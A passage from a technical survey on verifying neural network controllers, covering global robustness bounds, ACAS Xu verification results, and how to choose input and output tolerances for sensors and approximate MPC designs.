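For larger networks, they enclose each ReLU's behaviour between straight lines so that a fast linear solver can handle it. If the difference before the ReLU, Δy, lies between l ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0, the difference after it, Δx, satisfies

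l(u − Δy)/(u − l) ≤ Δx ≤ u(Δy − l)/(u − l).

In the example, this gives a bound of 0.275. The method works through the network a few layers at a time and uses an exact representation of the ReLUs that the lines fit worst.

#### How tight and how fast

The table shows results for networks that predict a car's fuel consumption, with ε = 0.001. The exact methods are Reluplex and a mixed-integer program with a yes/no variable for each ReLU.

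| Hidden neurons | Exact largest change | Proved bound | Reluplex | Mixed-integer program | Linked copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0583 | 0.0657 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 12 | 0.0527 | 0.0722 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| 16 | 0.0496 | 0.0653 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s |
| 32 | 0.0481 | 0.0673 | > 24 h | 74 s | 5 s |
| 64 | not found | 0.0731 | > 24 h | > 24 h | 50 s |

The proved bounds are 13% to 40% above the exact values where these are known. For the smallest network, an exact method is faster and more accurate, so the approximation is useful only for larger networks. The exact values also show that such networks can be steep. In the 8-neuron network, the outputs for some pair of inputs differ by 58 times as much as the inputs do.

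For three digit-reading networks with 1,416 to 5,824 hidden neurons, the proofs took 3.3 to 4.8 hours. No exact values exist for comparison, so Wang and colleagues searched for the largest change they could find. For one output of the largest network, they found a change of 0.519 and proved an upper bound of 1.521, so the true value lies between the two. In a 2023 summary, Wang, Huang and Zhu report that a later version for graphics processors handles all three networks within three hours and narrows these gaps by 9% to 60%.

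### A cruise-control system

Wang and colleagues applied their method to a simulated car that follows another. A network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a small camera image, and a linear formula computes the following car's acceleration from this estimate and its own speed. The network is a sensor rather than the controller, but its errors enter the closed loop just as a controller's would.

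From a model of the two cars, they calculated that the system stays safe as long as the distance estimate is never off by more than 0.14, in the simulator's units. They split the error into two parts:

- The network's error on an undisturbed image is at most 0.0730.
- If each pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range, the estimate changes by at most 0.0568.

The total is 0.1298, which is below 0.14. The second figure could not have come from local robustness around recorded images, because the car will see images that nobody recorded.

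Only 0.0568 is a proved bound. The 0.0730 is the largest error in the data set of 100,000 images, and a new image could produce a larger one. The conclusion holds as long as the error on undisturbed images never exceeds 0.0832, about 14% more than the worst recorded case. The safety claim therefore depends on how well the data set represents what the camera will see. Global robustness cannot establish this because it only compares the network's outputs with one another.

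In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with images altered to mislead the network, the error stayed within 0.14 for pixel changes of 2/255. At 5/255 it sometimes exceeded the limit, though no unsafe state occurred. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

### Results from 2026

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, from August 2026, presents a verifier called SABRE. It starts with an existing tool, RaVeN, which also tracks the differences between two copies of the network. If RaVeN's bound is too loose, SABRE splits the problem in two according to which copy has the larger value at a neuron. Most verifiers instead split by whether one ReLU is on or off, but SABRE splits on the difference because that is what the property limits. Some problems can remain undecided however often SABRE splits, since knowing the sign of a difference does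 not determine exactly how the ReLU changes it.

The tests consist of 817 problems. The table shows how many RaVeN solved and how many of the rest each splitting method solved. For ordinary splitting, it gives the result for the better of two variants.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by ordinary splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
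| Digits, convolutional network | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 109 of 230 ACAS Xu problems (47%), with a limit of seven minutes each. The networks have 300 ReLUs, far beyond what Reluplex could handle when checking global robustness in 2017. The input tolerance of ε = 0.1 was also large. If the inputs are scaled to a range of about 1, as is common for these networks, it corresponds to about 6,000 feet of distance and 36 degrees of direction. Sensor errors are much smaller than that, and a smaller ε makes the property easier to satisfy.

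Across all the benchmarks, 319 of the 817 problems (39%) were solved. The 587 image problems are also "global" only in a limited sense, because D is a small box around one image, in which each pixel can vary by at most 12/256, and the property compares pairs of inputs inside that box.

SABRE did worse overall than ordinary splitting on the photographs because of the smallest tolerance, ε = 1/256, where it added 5 solutions and ordinary splitting added 16. At ε = 3/256, SABRE added 8 and ordinary splitting added 4. The proposed explanation is that splitting on differences helps more when the differences are large, and that this network has unusually many ReLUs that can be either on or off.

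### Tiling the ACAS Xu domain

One can also avoid the second copy by dividing the domain into cells and bounding the outputs on each, because these bounds limit how much any two outputs from the same cell can differ. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example published with a 2026 software release, does this for one of the 45 networks, dividing each of the five inputs into 12 parts to make 248,832 cells.

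For each cell, the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same advice throughout the cell as at its centre. It took 16 seconds and proved this for 88,334 cells, or 35.5% of the domain. It found no cell where the property is false and left 160,498 undecided. The advice in every proved cell is "clear of conflict".

The undecided cells may violate the property even though no violations were found. If the network ever gives any other advice, a border must run through the undecided region, and the property is false in every cell that a border crosses. Each cell spans about 5,000 feet of distance, 30 degrees in each angle and roughly 100 feet per second in each speed, so a single cell can contain situations that call for different advice. Smaller cells would shrink the undecided region, but halving their width in all five dimensions would multiply their number by 32.

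Global robustness of the scores is harder to verify, because two inputs can be very close and still lie in different cells. MathWorks proposes repeating the tiling with the cells shifted by half their width, in every combination of the five input dimensions. Any two inputs at most half a cell apart then share at least one cell, so the widest output range over all the cells is a valid δ for every such pair. The 32 tilings contain about 6.4 million cells in total, and the computation took eight minutes.

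The printed code instead sets the shift to the full width of a cell, so each shifted cell coincides with one from the original tiling, and pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a cell wall remain unchecked. The largest output range is 205,590 both before and after the extra tilings, which is consistent with this. That figure is therefore not a proven bound for all nearby pairs.

The original tiling alone gives a valid bound. Two inputs at most one cell width apart in each direction lie in the same cell or in two cells that touch. The output at a shared point belongs to both cells' output ranges, so the two outputs differ by at most the sum of the widths of those ranges, or about 411,000. This bound is too large to be useful, given that property 1 limits one of the scores to 1500. Halving the shift in the code would produce the tilings that the text describes, but the bound would still be at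 least 205,590, because the original cells would still be checked.

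## Choosing the input tolerance ε

The choice of ε in a robustness property rests on an assumption about the world, that the reading that reaches the controller is never further than ε from the true value. A verifier cannot check this assumption because it analyses only the network. If a thermometer can be off by half a degree, a proof with ε = 0.1 degrees may be correct and still not cover many of the readings the controller will receive.

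The right ε also depends on which inputs engineers want to compare. If the command for an inaccurate reading should be close to the command for the true value, ε has to equal the largest possible error. If two successive readings of a plant that has not moved should give similar commands, ε has to be twice the largest error, because one reading may be too high and the other too low.

### Where input errors come from

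*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) lists three sources of error: sensor noise, mistakes by trained networks that interpret sensor data, and circumstances such as a tunnel that blocks the GPS signal. Rounding and delay add further error. For a worst-case guarantee, ε must be at least the sum of all the errors, because they can go in the same direction at once.

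If ACAS Xu gets the intruder's position from ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their positions, the error in the distance ρ to the intruder can be estimated from US federal regulations (eCFR). These require a position accuracy better than 0.05 nautical miles, or 304 feet. If the own aircraft's position is equally accurate, the distance can be off by 608 feet. The regulations also allow up to 0.6 seconds of uncorrected delay. An intruder flying at 1,200 feet per second, the highest speed in the networks' input domain, covers 720 feet in that time. The total possible error is therefore 1,328 feet, more than half of it due to delay.

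Unlike noise, delay often causes errors in a known direction. An outdated position makes an approaching intruder seem farther away than it is, so the distance reading can be 1,328 feet too high but only 608 feet too low. Separate upper and lower tolerances can express this, and the region is still a box.

Rounding is usually a smaller matter. For the cooling tower's temperatures, it adds at most 0.05 degrees.

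Lin and colleagues, whose method carries such errors through the closed loop, point out that one can always choose bounds large enough to contain every error that occurs in operation, but that larger bounds make the analysis more conservative. During a GPS outage in a long tunnel, the error keeps growing, so it is more practical to detect the outage and switch to a fallback than to enlarge ε.

### One tolerance for several units

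The maximum norm compares changes in different inputs without regard to their units, but in ACAS Xu a change of 1 in ρ is one foot, while a change of 1 in θ is one radian, or about 57 degrees. The usual remedy is to divide each input by the length of its range and express ε as a fraction of that range. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) lists the ACAS Xu input ranges, which can be used to convert ε = 0.05 into physical units.

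| Input | Range | 0.05 of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ | 0 to 60,760 feet | 3,038 feet |
| Direction θ | −180 to 180 degrees | 18 degrees |
| Heading ψ | −180 to 180 degrees | 18 degrees |
| Own speed | 100 to 1200 feet per second | 55 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1200 feet per second | 60 feet per second |

Published experiments use such tolerances. For example, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) repeats an earlier test that varies distance and direction by up to 5% of their ranges around 25 reference inputs. For distance, 5% is 3,038 feet, more than twice the 1,328 feet calculated above. If the intruder is 2,000 feet away in the reference input, the region includes a distance of zero.

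When ε is a share of the input range, the physical error it represents also depends on the width of that range. In the open-source version of the system that Christensen and colleagues use, distances go up to 56,000 feet, while the aviation standard goes up to about 85,000. With the same sensor, ε = 0.05 would mean 2,800 feet in the first and about 4,250 in the second.

The repair is to give each input its own tolerance ε_i, in its own unit, and require that

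for every x with |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε_i (i = 1, …, n), ‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ ≤ δ.

When every ε_i is positive, giving each input its own tolerance ε_i is the same as dividing each input by its ε_i and using the maximum norm with a tolerance of 1. An input whose value is known exactly gets ε_i = 0. The region is a box, so verifiers can handle it as before.

The tolerances may also need to vary between reference inputs. A sideways position error of 304 feet shifts the direction θ by about 17 degrees if the intruder is 1,000 feet away, but by only 0.3 degrees if it is 60,000 feet away. So a tolerance of 18 degrees is realistic for a very close intruder but about sixty times too large for a distant one.

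### Noise and attackers

Engineers can justify a limit on noise by comparing the sensor's readings with known values, or by relying on the manufacturer's measurements. Those measurements are no evidence about an attacker, who picks whichever error does the most harm. An attacker's limit has to come from something that would prevent or expose a larger change. For example, if the software compares two distance sensors and rejects readings more than 100 feet apart, an attacker who controls one sensor can falsify the distance by at most 100 feet plus the other sensor's error. If the attacker can forge the intruder's broadcasts and the software has nothing to compare them with, the tolerance has to cover the input's whole range.

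Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a defence called CARRL for controllers whose readings may be wrong for either reason. It applies to networks that estimate the total future reward of each available action. Such a controller normally takes the action with the highest estimate at the current reading. CARRL instead assumes that the true state may be anywhere in a box around the reading, computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's estimate over this box, and takes the action with the highest bound.

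To get the bound for one action, CARRL finds a linear function A·x + c that never exceeds the network's estimate on the box. If the reading is x0, the lowest value of this function on the box is

A·x0 + c − Σ ε_i·|A_i|.

The sum is the largest reduction that errors within the tolerances can cause. For a small network that balances a pole on a cart, the whole computation took 0.68 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.24 for running the network alone.

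With perfect readings, that network balanced the pole for the full 200 steps. Attacks that changed each input by up to 0.075 reduced the average to 105 steps. Larger random errors, of up to 0.5, reduced it only to 145. With ε = 0.1, CARRL restored the average under attack to 200.

Against the attacker, the best ε for the defence was close to the attacker's actual limit, but against random noise it was smaller than the noise limit. Everett and colleagues explain that their attacker always goes to the edge of the box, while random errors mostly fall inside it. Setting ε higher than necessary did harm. In a simulation where a robot had to pass a moving obstacle, the reward dropped sharply once ε exceeded about 0.2, and at 2.0 the robot ran away and never reached its goal.

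CARRL also certifies how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the true state. The certificate assumes that the true state lies in the box and that the network's reward estimates are correct. Everett and colleagues suspect that these estimates are wrong when a very cautious robot moves into situations unlike those it was trained on.

#### A budget for the whole run

CARRL's tolerance applies afresh at every step. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead give the attacker a budget for the whole run. If d_t is the change to the reading at step t, they require

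(Σ ‖d_t‖_p^p)^(1/p) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all steps and p is a fixed number, at least 1. With p = 2, ε = 1 and 200 steps, the attacker can change a single reading by 1 or every reading by 0.07.

Li and colleagues prove lower bounds on a measure of total reward that penalises variable results, for controllers that add random noise to their inputs. The noise makes the analysis tractable. Training a controller to avoid risk generally raised the bounds, especially for large perturbation budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered them.

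A fixed limit on the total perturbation over a run suits an attacker who risks detection with every change, but not ordinary sensor noise, which continues for as long as the controller runs. An error of 0.1 at each of 200 steps already adds up to 1.41 in the L2 norm, and a longer run would add more.

### The shape of the region

The Euclidean norm measures distance by

‖x − x′‖₂ = √(Σ (x_i − x′_i)²),

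and the inputs within ε of x0 then form a ball. If all six of the wrench's inputs are off by the same amount, the ball allows each an error of only 0.41ε, while the box of the maximum norm allows each the full ε. The box therefore suits separate sensors, but for two coordinates of one position the ball can be better. An accuracy of 304 feet describes a circle around the true position, and a box with a tolerance of 304 feet in each coordinate also contains corners 430 feet away.

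Neither shape describes errors that tend to occur together. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego et al., 2026) deals with such errors at CERN. Crystal collimators are bent crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam into an absorber. They work only at a precise angle, so operators rotate each crystal while two monitors record beam losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. A network classifies segments of both signals to help the operators find that angle.

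Each monitor has its own electronic noise, but fluctuations of the beam affect both at once. For monitor c at time t, Fink and colleagues therefore write the error as

a_c·u_t + b_c·v_{t,c}, with u_t and v_{t,c} between −1 and 1.

Both monitors share the u_t term, while each v_{t,c} term is specific to one monitor. The group measured the noise in normal signals and chose a = 0.10 and b = 0.02 as cautious upper limits. Both values are multiples of the signal's standard deviation because this differs between the monitors, and a single absolute limit would be negligible for a signal that varies strongly and too large for one that varies little.

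In these units, each monitor can be off by up to 0.12. A box with ε = 0.12 contains all such errors, but it also includes cases where one monitor is 0.12 too high and the other is 0.12 too low, a difference of 0.24. Under the group's model the difference can't exceed 0.04, so many counterexamples in the box would be readings that can't occur.

Standard tools can still handle the correlated errors. Every u_t and v_{t,c} lies between −1 and 1, so their possible values form a box, and a linear layer in front of the network turns them into errors in the signals.

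#### How much the noise model changes the result

The network receives normalised signals, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the stretch. An attack program that changes the normalised values directly can produce inputs that no signal would give, because changing a single value moves the mean away from 0. When the group attacked this way with a single ε of 0.12, only 9.5% of the 296 test cases seemed robust. The figure rose to 76.7% once the group discarded the counterexamples that exceeded the noise limits or no longer changed the classification after the usual processing.

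The next table shows how often attacks failed when they followed the correlated noise model and the real processing from the start. The second network was trained further on altered signals.

| a | b | Original network | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

These percentages are upper limits, because an attack can miss counterexamples. Fink and colleagues did not attempt a proof, since few verifiers support division by a standard deviation that depends on the input. Doubling the noise limits from their measured values halves the original network's result, so a careless guess at the noise could easily change whether the network passes.

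### The largest tolerance that a network withstands

One can also compute the largest ε at which the network still passes, instead of choosing ε first. Bosman, Berger and colleagues call this the critical ε of a reference input in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. A binary search finds it by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval. Seven queries narrow the interval [0, 0.1] to a width of less than 0.001. If a query runs out of time, the search may give only a lower bound on the critical ε, so Bosman and colleagues run several queries with different values of ε in parallel.

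Engineers can then compare the critical ε with the sensor's data sheet. In the *Reluplex* experiments on one ACAS Xu network, the critical ε was between 0.025 and 0.05 at two of five reference inputs. At the other three, the network was still robust at 0.1, the largest value tested. If ε is a share of each input's range, a proof at 0.025 covers distance errors of up to 1,519 feet, which is more than the possible error of 1,328 feet. But it covers errors of only 30 feet per second in the intruder's speed, less than the almost 33 that the US rule allows for broadcast velocities.

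Each input can have its own tolerance. If e_i is the largest error of input i, one can set ε_i = s·e_i and search for the largest factor s at which the network passes. The network withstands the sensors' errors if s is at least 1. If s is 1.5, the network would still pass if every e_i were 50% larger.

*VeNuS* (2022) describes a more flexible search that uses the verifier to find the directions in which the region can still grow. On image networks, its regions were on average 1.28 times as wide as those with a single ε. For a controller, extra width is useful only for inputs whose sensors are inaccurate, so a search that maximises size alone may widen the region along the wrong inputs.

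#### How the critical ε varies between inputs

Bosman and colleagues computed critical values for 12 networks that classify handwritten digits. For 11 of them, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. With such a distribution, a few inputs have very large critical values, which raise the average above what a typical input withstands. There is also no positive ε that every input withstands, as expected when some inputs lie close to a border between two answers.

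Critical ε values did not differ significantly between training and test inputs, so in this case using training data did not overstate the networks' robustness. An input with a high critical ε on one network usually had a high one on the others. Training on altered images raised the critical values in most cases, and most of the resulting distributions were not log-normal. These networks all classify images, so the shape of the distribution for a controller has to be checked separately.

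In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues condense the distribution into one number, the largest ε that all but a chosen share of inputs, such as 5%, withstand. In their tests, about 200 critical values were enough to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, or 100 assuming a log-normal distribution. They argue that experts find it easier to choose an acceptable failure rate than an ε. The resulting ε is useful for comparing networks, but someone still has to compare it with the sensor's error. It also matters which inputs make up the 5%, since for ACAS Xu they might be the encounters in which the aircraft are closest.

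#### Choosing ε because the proof succeeds

If engineers keep reducing ε until the proof succeeds, they will end up near the critical value, which depends on the network, whatever the sensor's error is. They can then no longer tell from the proof whether the network is too sensitive for its sensor. It is therefore better to write down ε and the reasons for it before running the verifier.

If the critical ε is too small, engineers can retrain the network, install a better sensor, average several readings (which adds delay), or accept a larger δ if the plant tolerates it.

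### Noise without a limit

Many data sheets give a standard deviation rather than a maximum error. If the noise follows a normal distribution, errors can be arbitrarily large, so only an infinite ε would cover every reading, as Everett and colleagues note. They suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers 95% of readings.

This 95% applies to one sensor. With six independent sensors, all six errors are within two standard deviations only 76% of the time. For a controller like the wrench's, which runs 1,000 times a second, about 240 evaluations per second would fall outside the proof. Covering all six sensors 95% of the time requires a tolerance of 2.63 standard deviations. With a tolerance of six standard deviations, a reading would fall outside it about once a day if the noise follows a normal distribution that far out, which is hard to confirm by measurement.

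The shape of the region also affects how many readings it covers. A Euclidean ball with a radius of two standard deviations covers only 32% of readings from six sensors, because it leaves out most cases in which several sensors have moderate errors at once.

If engineers know the standard deviation of the readings but not their distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 1 − 1/k² of the readings lie within k standard deviations of the mean. At least 75% lie within two standard deviations, and at least 95% lie within about 4.5.

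Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, avoids choosing a largest error. The method needs only the mean and the covariance, which records how strongly the errors vary and which of them vary together. One chooses a risk level, say 5%, and defines a loss that is positive when the output is unsafe. The proof then shows that the average loss over the worst 5% of cases is not positive, for any distribution with that mean and covariance. Unsafe outputs can still occur, but in at most 5% of cases, and they can't be so bad that they push this average above zero. (Kishida writes ε for the risk level, which has nothing to do with an input tolerance.)

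The US rule on position broadcasts handles unbounded noise by setting two radii. The first, 304 feet, contains the true position with 95% probability. The second, less than 0.2 nautical miles (1,215 feet), must contain it except with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or per sample. As shares of the ACAS Xu distance range, the two radii are 0.005 and 0.02. The rule also allows equipment faults to produce misleading data with a probability of up to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, a hundred times the hourly limit for the second radius. The resulting errors can be of any size.

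## Choosing the output tolerance δ

A verifier can prove that a command is never off by more than 0.2, but whether an error of that size does harm depends on the plant. The largest error the plant can tolerate sets an upper limit on δ. The tolerance also has a lower limit, because even a perfect controller changes its command when its input changes.

### The largest error the plant can absorb

Take a plant with one state x and one command u, where

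next x = 1.1x + 0.5u.

Without control, x grows by 10% per step. The intended controller, u = −1.2x, gives next x = 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step and settles at the target, 0.

Suppose a network replaces this controller, and its command at step t differs from the intended one by e_t, with |e_t| ≤ δ. Then

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.5e_t.

Each error moves the state by at most 0.5δ, and this contribution halves at every later step. After t steps,

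|x_t| ≤ 0.5^t·|x_0| + 0.5δ·(1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5^{t−1}).

The geometric series in brackets equals 2(1 − 0.5^t), so

|x_t| ≤ 0.5^t·|x_0| + δ·(1 − 0.5^t).

The first term shrinks toward zero, so in the long run the state is at most δ from the target. If the permitted deviation is 0.2, δ is therefore 0.2. A larger δ would allow too large a deviation, because a constant error of δ can hold the plant at x = δ. At x = 0.2, for example, the intended command is −0.24 and the weakest permitted one is −0.04. With the weakest command, the next state is 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.2, so the state doesn't change.

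The deviation equals δ only because of the numbers chosen here. For a plant with next x = ax + bu and a controller u = −kx, let c = a − bk. If |c| is below 1, the long-run deviation is at most |b|·δ/(1 − |c|). With the lower-gain controller u = −0.4x, c is 0.9 and the deviation can reach 5δ, so keeping it within the same limit of 0.2 requires δ to be at most 0.04.

### The smallest δ that a correct controller can meet

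The error e_t compares the network with the intended controller at the same state. Local robustness around the network's own output compares the network's commands at two different inputs, so δ has to allow for the change in a correct controller's command between them. When its input changes by 0.1, the intended controller changes its command by 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12. With ε = 0.1, a network that copies the intended controller perfectly fails the property for any δ below 0.12.

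If the sensor can be off by 0.1, both kinds of error use up the same 0.2. Write κ for the intended controller, x for the true state and x̂ for the reading. The command error is then

f(x̂) − κ(x) = [f(x̂) − f(x)] + [f(x) − κ(x)].

Local robustness limits the first bracketed term, and the second is the network's imitation error. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) splits the error in the same way to bound how far a control loop with a neural network drifts from a trusted reference loop. In the example, the δ for local robustness must lie between 0.12 and 0.2, which leaves 0.2 − δ for imitation error.

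The next table shows both limits for three intended controllers, with ε = 0.1 and a permitted deviation of 0.2.

| Intended controller | Next x without errors | Smallest δ | Largest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.4x | 0.9x | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| u = −1.2x | 0.5x | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| u = −2.2x | 0 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

A gentler controller reacts less to sensor errors but takes longer to correct them. With u = −0.4x, the two limits are equal, which leaves no margin for imitation error.

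For most real controllers, engineers have to estimate the gain. Alsmeier and colleagues measured the slope of an MPC for a chemical reactor at 10,000 points and found a maximum of 3.15. A sensor error of 0.01 can therefore change the command by about 0.03, out of a total range of 0.5. The slope may be higher between the sampled points.

#### Controllers that switch sharply

A thermostat that switches a heater from 1 to 0 at 20 degrees has no finite gain at that point. For reference inputs within ε of 20 degrees, local robustness fails for every δ below 1, and δ = 1 allows every command. A smaller ε narrows the range of affected reference inputs, but the same problem remains within that range.

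For such a controller, it makes more sense to limit the readings at which the output switches. If switching is acceptable anywhere from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees, two input-box properties are enough: the output is 1 at all readings below 19.5 and 0 at all readings above 20.5. A network that switches at 18 degrees would violate the first property, even though it would satisfy local robustness with δ = 1.

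Imitation error has the same difficulty. If a network switches at 20.1 degrees instead of 20, its error between those temperatures is the full command, even though the effect on the room is very small. An MPC's command can also jump, so the error bound that Alsmeier and colleagues prove requires a training sample on the same smooth piece of the control law as the current state. They point out that dense sampling alone does not ensure this, because the nearest sample may lie on the other side of a jump.

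### Error limits in approximate MPC

A short calculation like the one above is rarely possible with a nonlinear plant and several constraints. Researchers who replace an MPC with a network often choose δ first instead, and then design the MPC to withstand command errors of that size.

An ordinary MPC may tolerate almost no error, because its best plan often runs along a constraint. In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) trained a network to imitate an ordinary MPC that controls the water levels in two connected tanks. The network's ten-step plans satisfied all the constraints for only 38.56% of the 6,372 starting states in its own training data. A correction procedure raised this to 99.92%.

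Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, leave room for errors in the MPC itself. Their MPC plans with tighter limits than the real ones. For step k of the plan, it shrinks the permitted region by the fraction

s·(1 − q^k)/(1 − q),

where s is proportional to the tolerated command error and q, a number below 1, describes how quickly feedback corrects errors. This is the geometric series from the scalar plant again.

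Their theorem assumes, among other things, that feedback can pull nearby trajectories of the plant together. Suppose the command error never exceeds δ (they write η). Then, from every starting state for which the MPC has a solution, the plant respects its state and command limits at all times and converges to a region around the target. The size of that region depends on δ. What remains is to show that the network satisfies

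‖f(x) − MPC(x)‖∞ ≤ δ

at every state the plant can reach.

Their example is a chemical reactor with two states, each allowed to deviate by up to 0.2 from its target, and a coolant flow between 0 and 2. They chose δ = 0.0051, or 0.26% of the flow range. With s = 0.0022 and q = √0.9913, the permitted region shrinks by about 27% by the end of the 180-step plan, and a δ four times as large would eliminate it entirely.

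For the same reactor, Hertneck and colleagues calculate that an earlier robust design would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which is too small to realistically achieve by training a network. The two tolerances differ by 38 orders of magnitude, so a δ obtained this way depends on the method of proof as well as on the plant, and the plant may well tolerate a larger error.

This δ is also unsuitable for a local robustness check. Near the target, the design relies on the linear law u = −46.01x₁ + 101.74x₂. If both readings are off by 0.0001 in opposite directions, the command changes by 0.0148, almost three times the tolerance, so even a network that reproduced this law exactly would fail the check.

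#### Why samples give only a statistical guarantee

Hertneck and colleagues trained their network on 1.6 million solutions of the MPC and then simulated 34,980 runs from random starting states. A run passed if the error stayed within 0.0051 at every step until the plant was close to the target. They counted whole runs because the states within one run are not independent of each other. The pass rate was 99.87%. To allow for chance, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts

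√(ln(2/0.01)/(2 × 34,980)) ≈ 0.0087.

This gives 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs from random starting states stay within the limit, and are therefore stable and satisfy the constraints. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core PC.

About 45 of the simulated runs exceeded the limit δ, so the inequality the theorem requires is false for some states. Those runs may still have been safe, because staying within δ is sufficient for safety but may not be necessary. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee their safety. The percentage holds only for starting states drawn in the same way as in the test.

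More runs would improve the figure but never give certainty. If N runs all pass, they show with 99% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 4.6/N. Wang, Margellos and Cannon have the same problem with a bound that may fail for up to 5% of the states in each part of the domain. They state that such a bound does not by itself establish their closed-loop guarantees, which require the bound to hold at every state.

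#### Exact and certified error limits

For a linear plant and a ReLU network, the largest difference between the network's command and the MPC's can be computed exactly. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, write the network and the MPC optimality conditions as linear constraints with binary variables. A solver then finds the state at which the two commands differ most. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute the same maximum difference and compare it with the disturbance that a robust MPC can withstand. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) uses the same formulation.

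Fabiani and Goulart tested six arrangements of masses connected by springs and dampers, with every command between −1 and 1. The worst errors ranged from 0.002 to 0.283 and took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes to compute. All these errors were below the tolerated values, which ranged from 0.47 to 1.78.

Meeting a tolerance this large is weak evidence of good control. In two of the six cases the tolerated error was above 1.5, so a network that always outputs 0 would have passed, because its error can't exceed 1. There is some reason to accept such a network, since damped masses attached to walls come to rest without any control. Fabiani and Goulart also chose a setting that maximises the tolerated error but reduces the guaranteed speed of convergence.

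Nonlinear plants require further assumptions. In *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) reuse Hertneck's reactor example but replace the network with a formula that interpolates between MPC solutions. Their algorithm adds samples until an error bound falls below δ everywhere. This took nine hours, and the resulting controller computes a command in under 50 microseconds. But the bound relies on an estimate, extrapolated from samples, of how complicated the MPC's control law is, and they acknowledge that this estimate may occasionally fail.

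The certificate of Alsmeier and colleagues also depends on estimated slopes. For their four-state reactor, they set δ = 0.05 and needed 6.4 million samples. In 16,000 evaluations on new trajectories, the largest error was 0.00086, so the network was far more accurate than the certificate could show.

### What a larger or smaller tolerance costs

A larger δ weakens the guarantee, as a wider output set does. In the scalar example, the guaranteed deviation grows in proportion to δ. In a robust MPC, a larger δ also shrinks the set of states in which the controller may operate.

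Alsmeier and colleagues show how large this loss can be for a simulated drone that moves up and down. They allow a thrust error of 3 newtons in a range of 60. By the end of the 30-step plan, the tightened limits have cut the permitted range of heights by 31% and that of speeds by 37%. The loss is this large because their calculation does not rely on feedback to correct errors during the plan, so each error grows by 5% per step instead of fading. They mention that additional feedback within the design could slow this growth. For the scalar plant, the same approach would use the plant's own growth factor of 1.1 in place of 0.5, and the bound after 30 steps would be 82δ instead of δ.

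A smaller δ requires denser samples. Alsmeier and colleagues reserve 0.01 of the reactor's tolerance of 0.05 for errors at the samples, which leaves 0.04. Reducing δ to 0.03 would leave 0.02, halving the permitted distance to the nearest sample. With four inputs, that would take about 16 times as many samples, or roughly 100 million.

### Tolerances that vary across the domain

A constant δ allows the same error at the target as far away from it, so it guarantees only that the plant gets near the target. If the error in the scalar example is at most 0.4|x|, then

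|next x| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5 × 0.4|x| = 0.7|x|,

and the state converges to 0. Any factor below 1 in place of 0.4 would also work, though a larger factor means slower convergence. Fabiani and Goulart use a condition of this kind near the target, limiting how fast the error grows with distance. Four of their six networks met it. The other two also performed well in simulation, which again shows that such conditions are stricter than necessary.

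No network can be expected to have exactly zero error at the target unless someone builds it that way. A more practical limit adds a constant:

|e_t| ≤ 0.12 + 0.4|x_t|.

Now |next x| ≤ 0.7|x| + 0.06, so the long-run deviation is at most 0.06/(1 − 0.7) = 0.2, the same as with the constant δ of 0.2. The network may be off by up to 0.92 at x = 2, but when x is within 0.2 of the target, it must be more accurate than the constant δ required.

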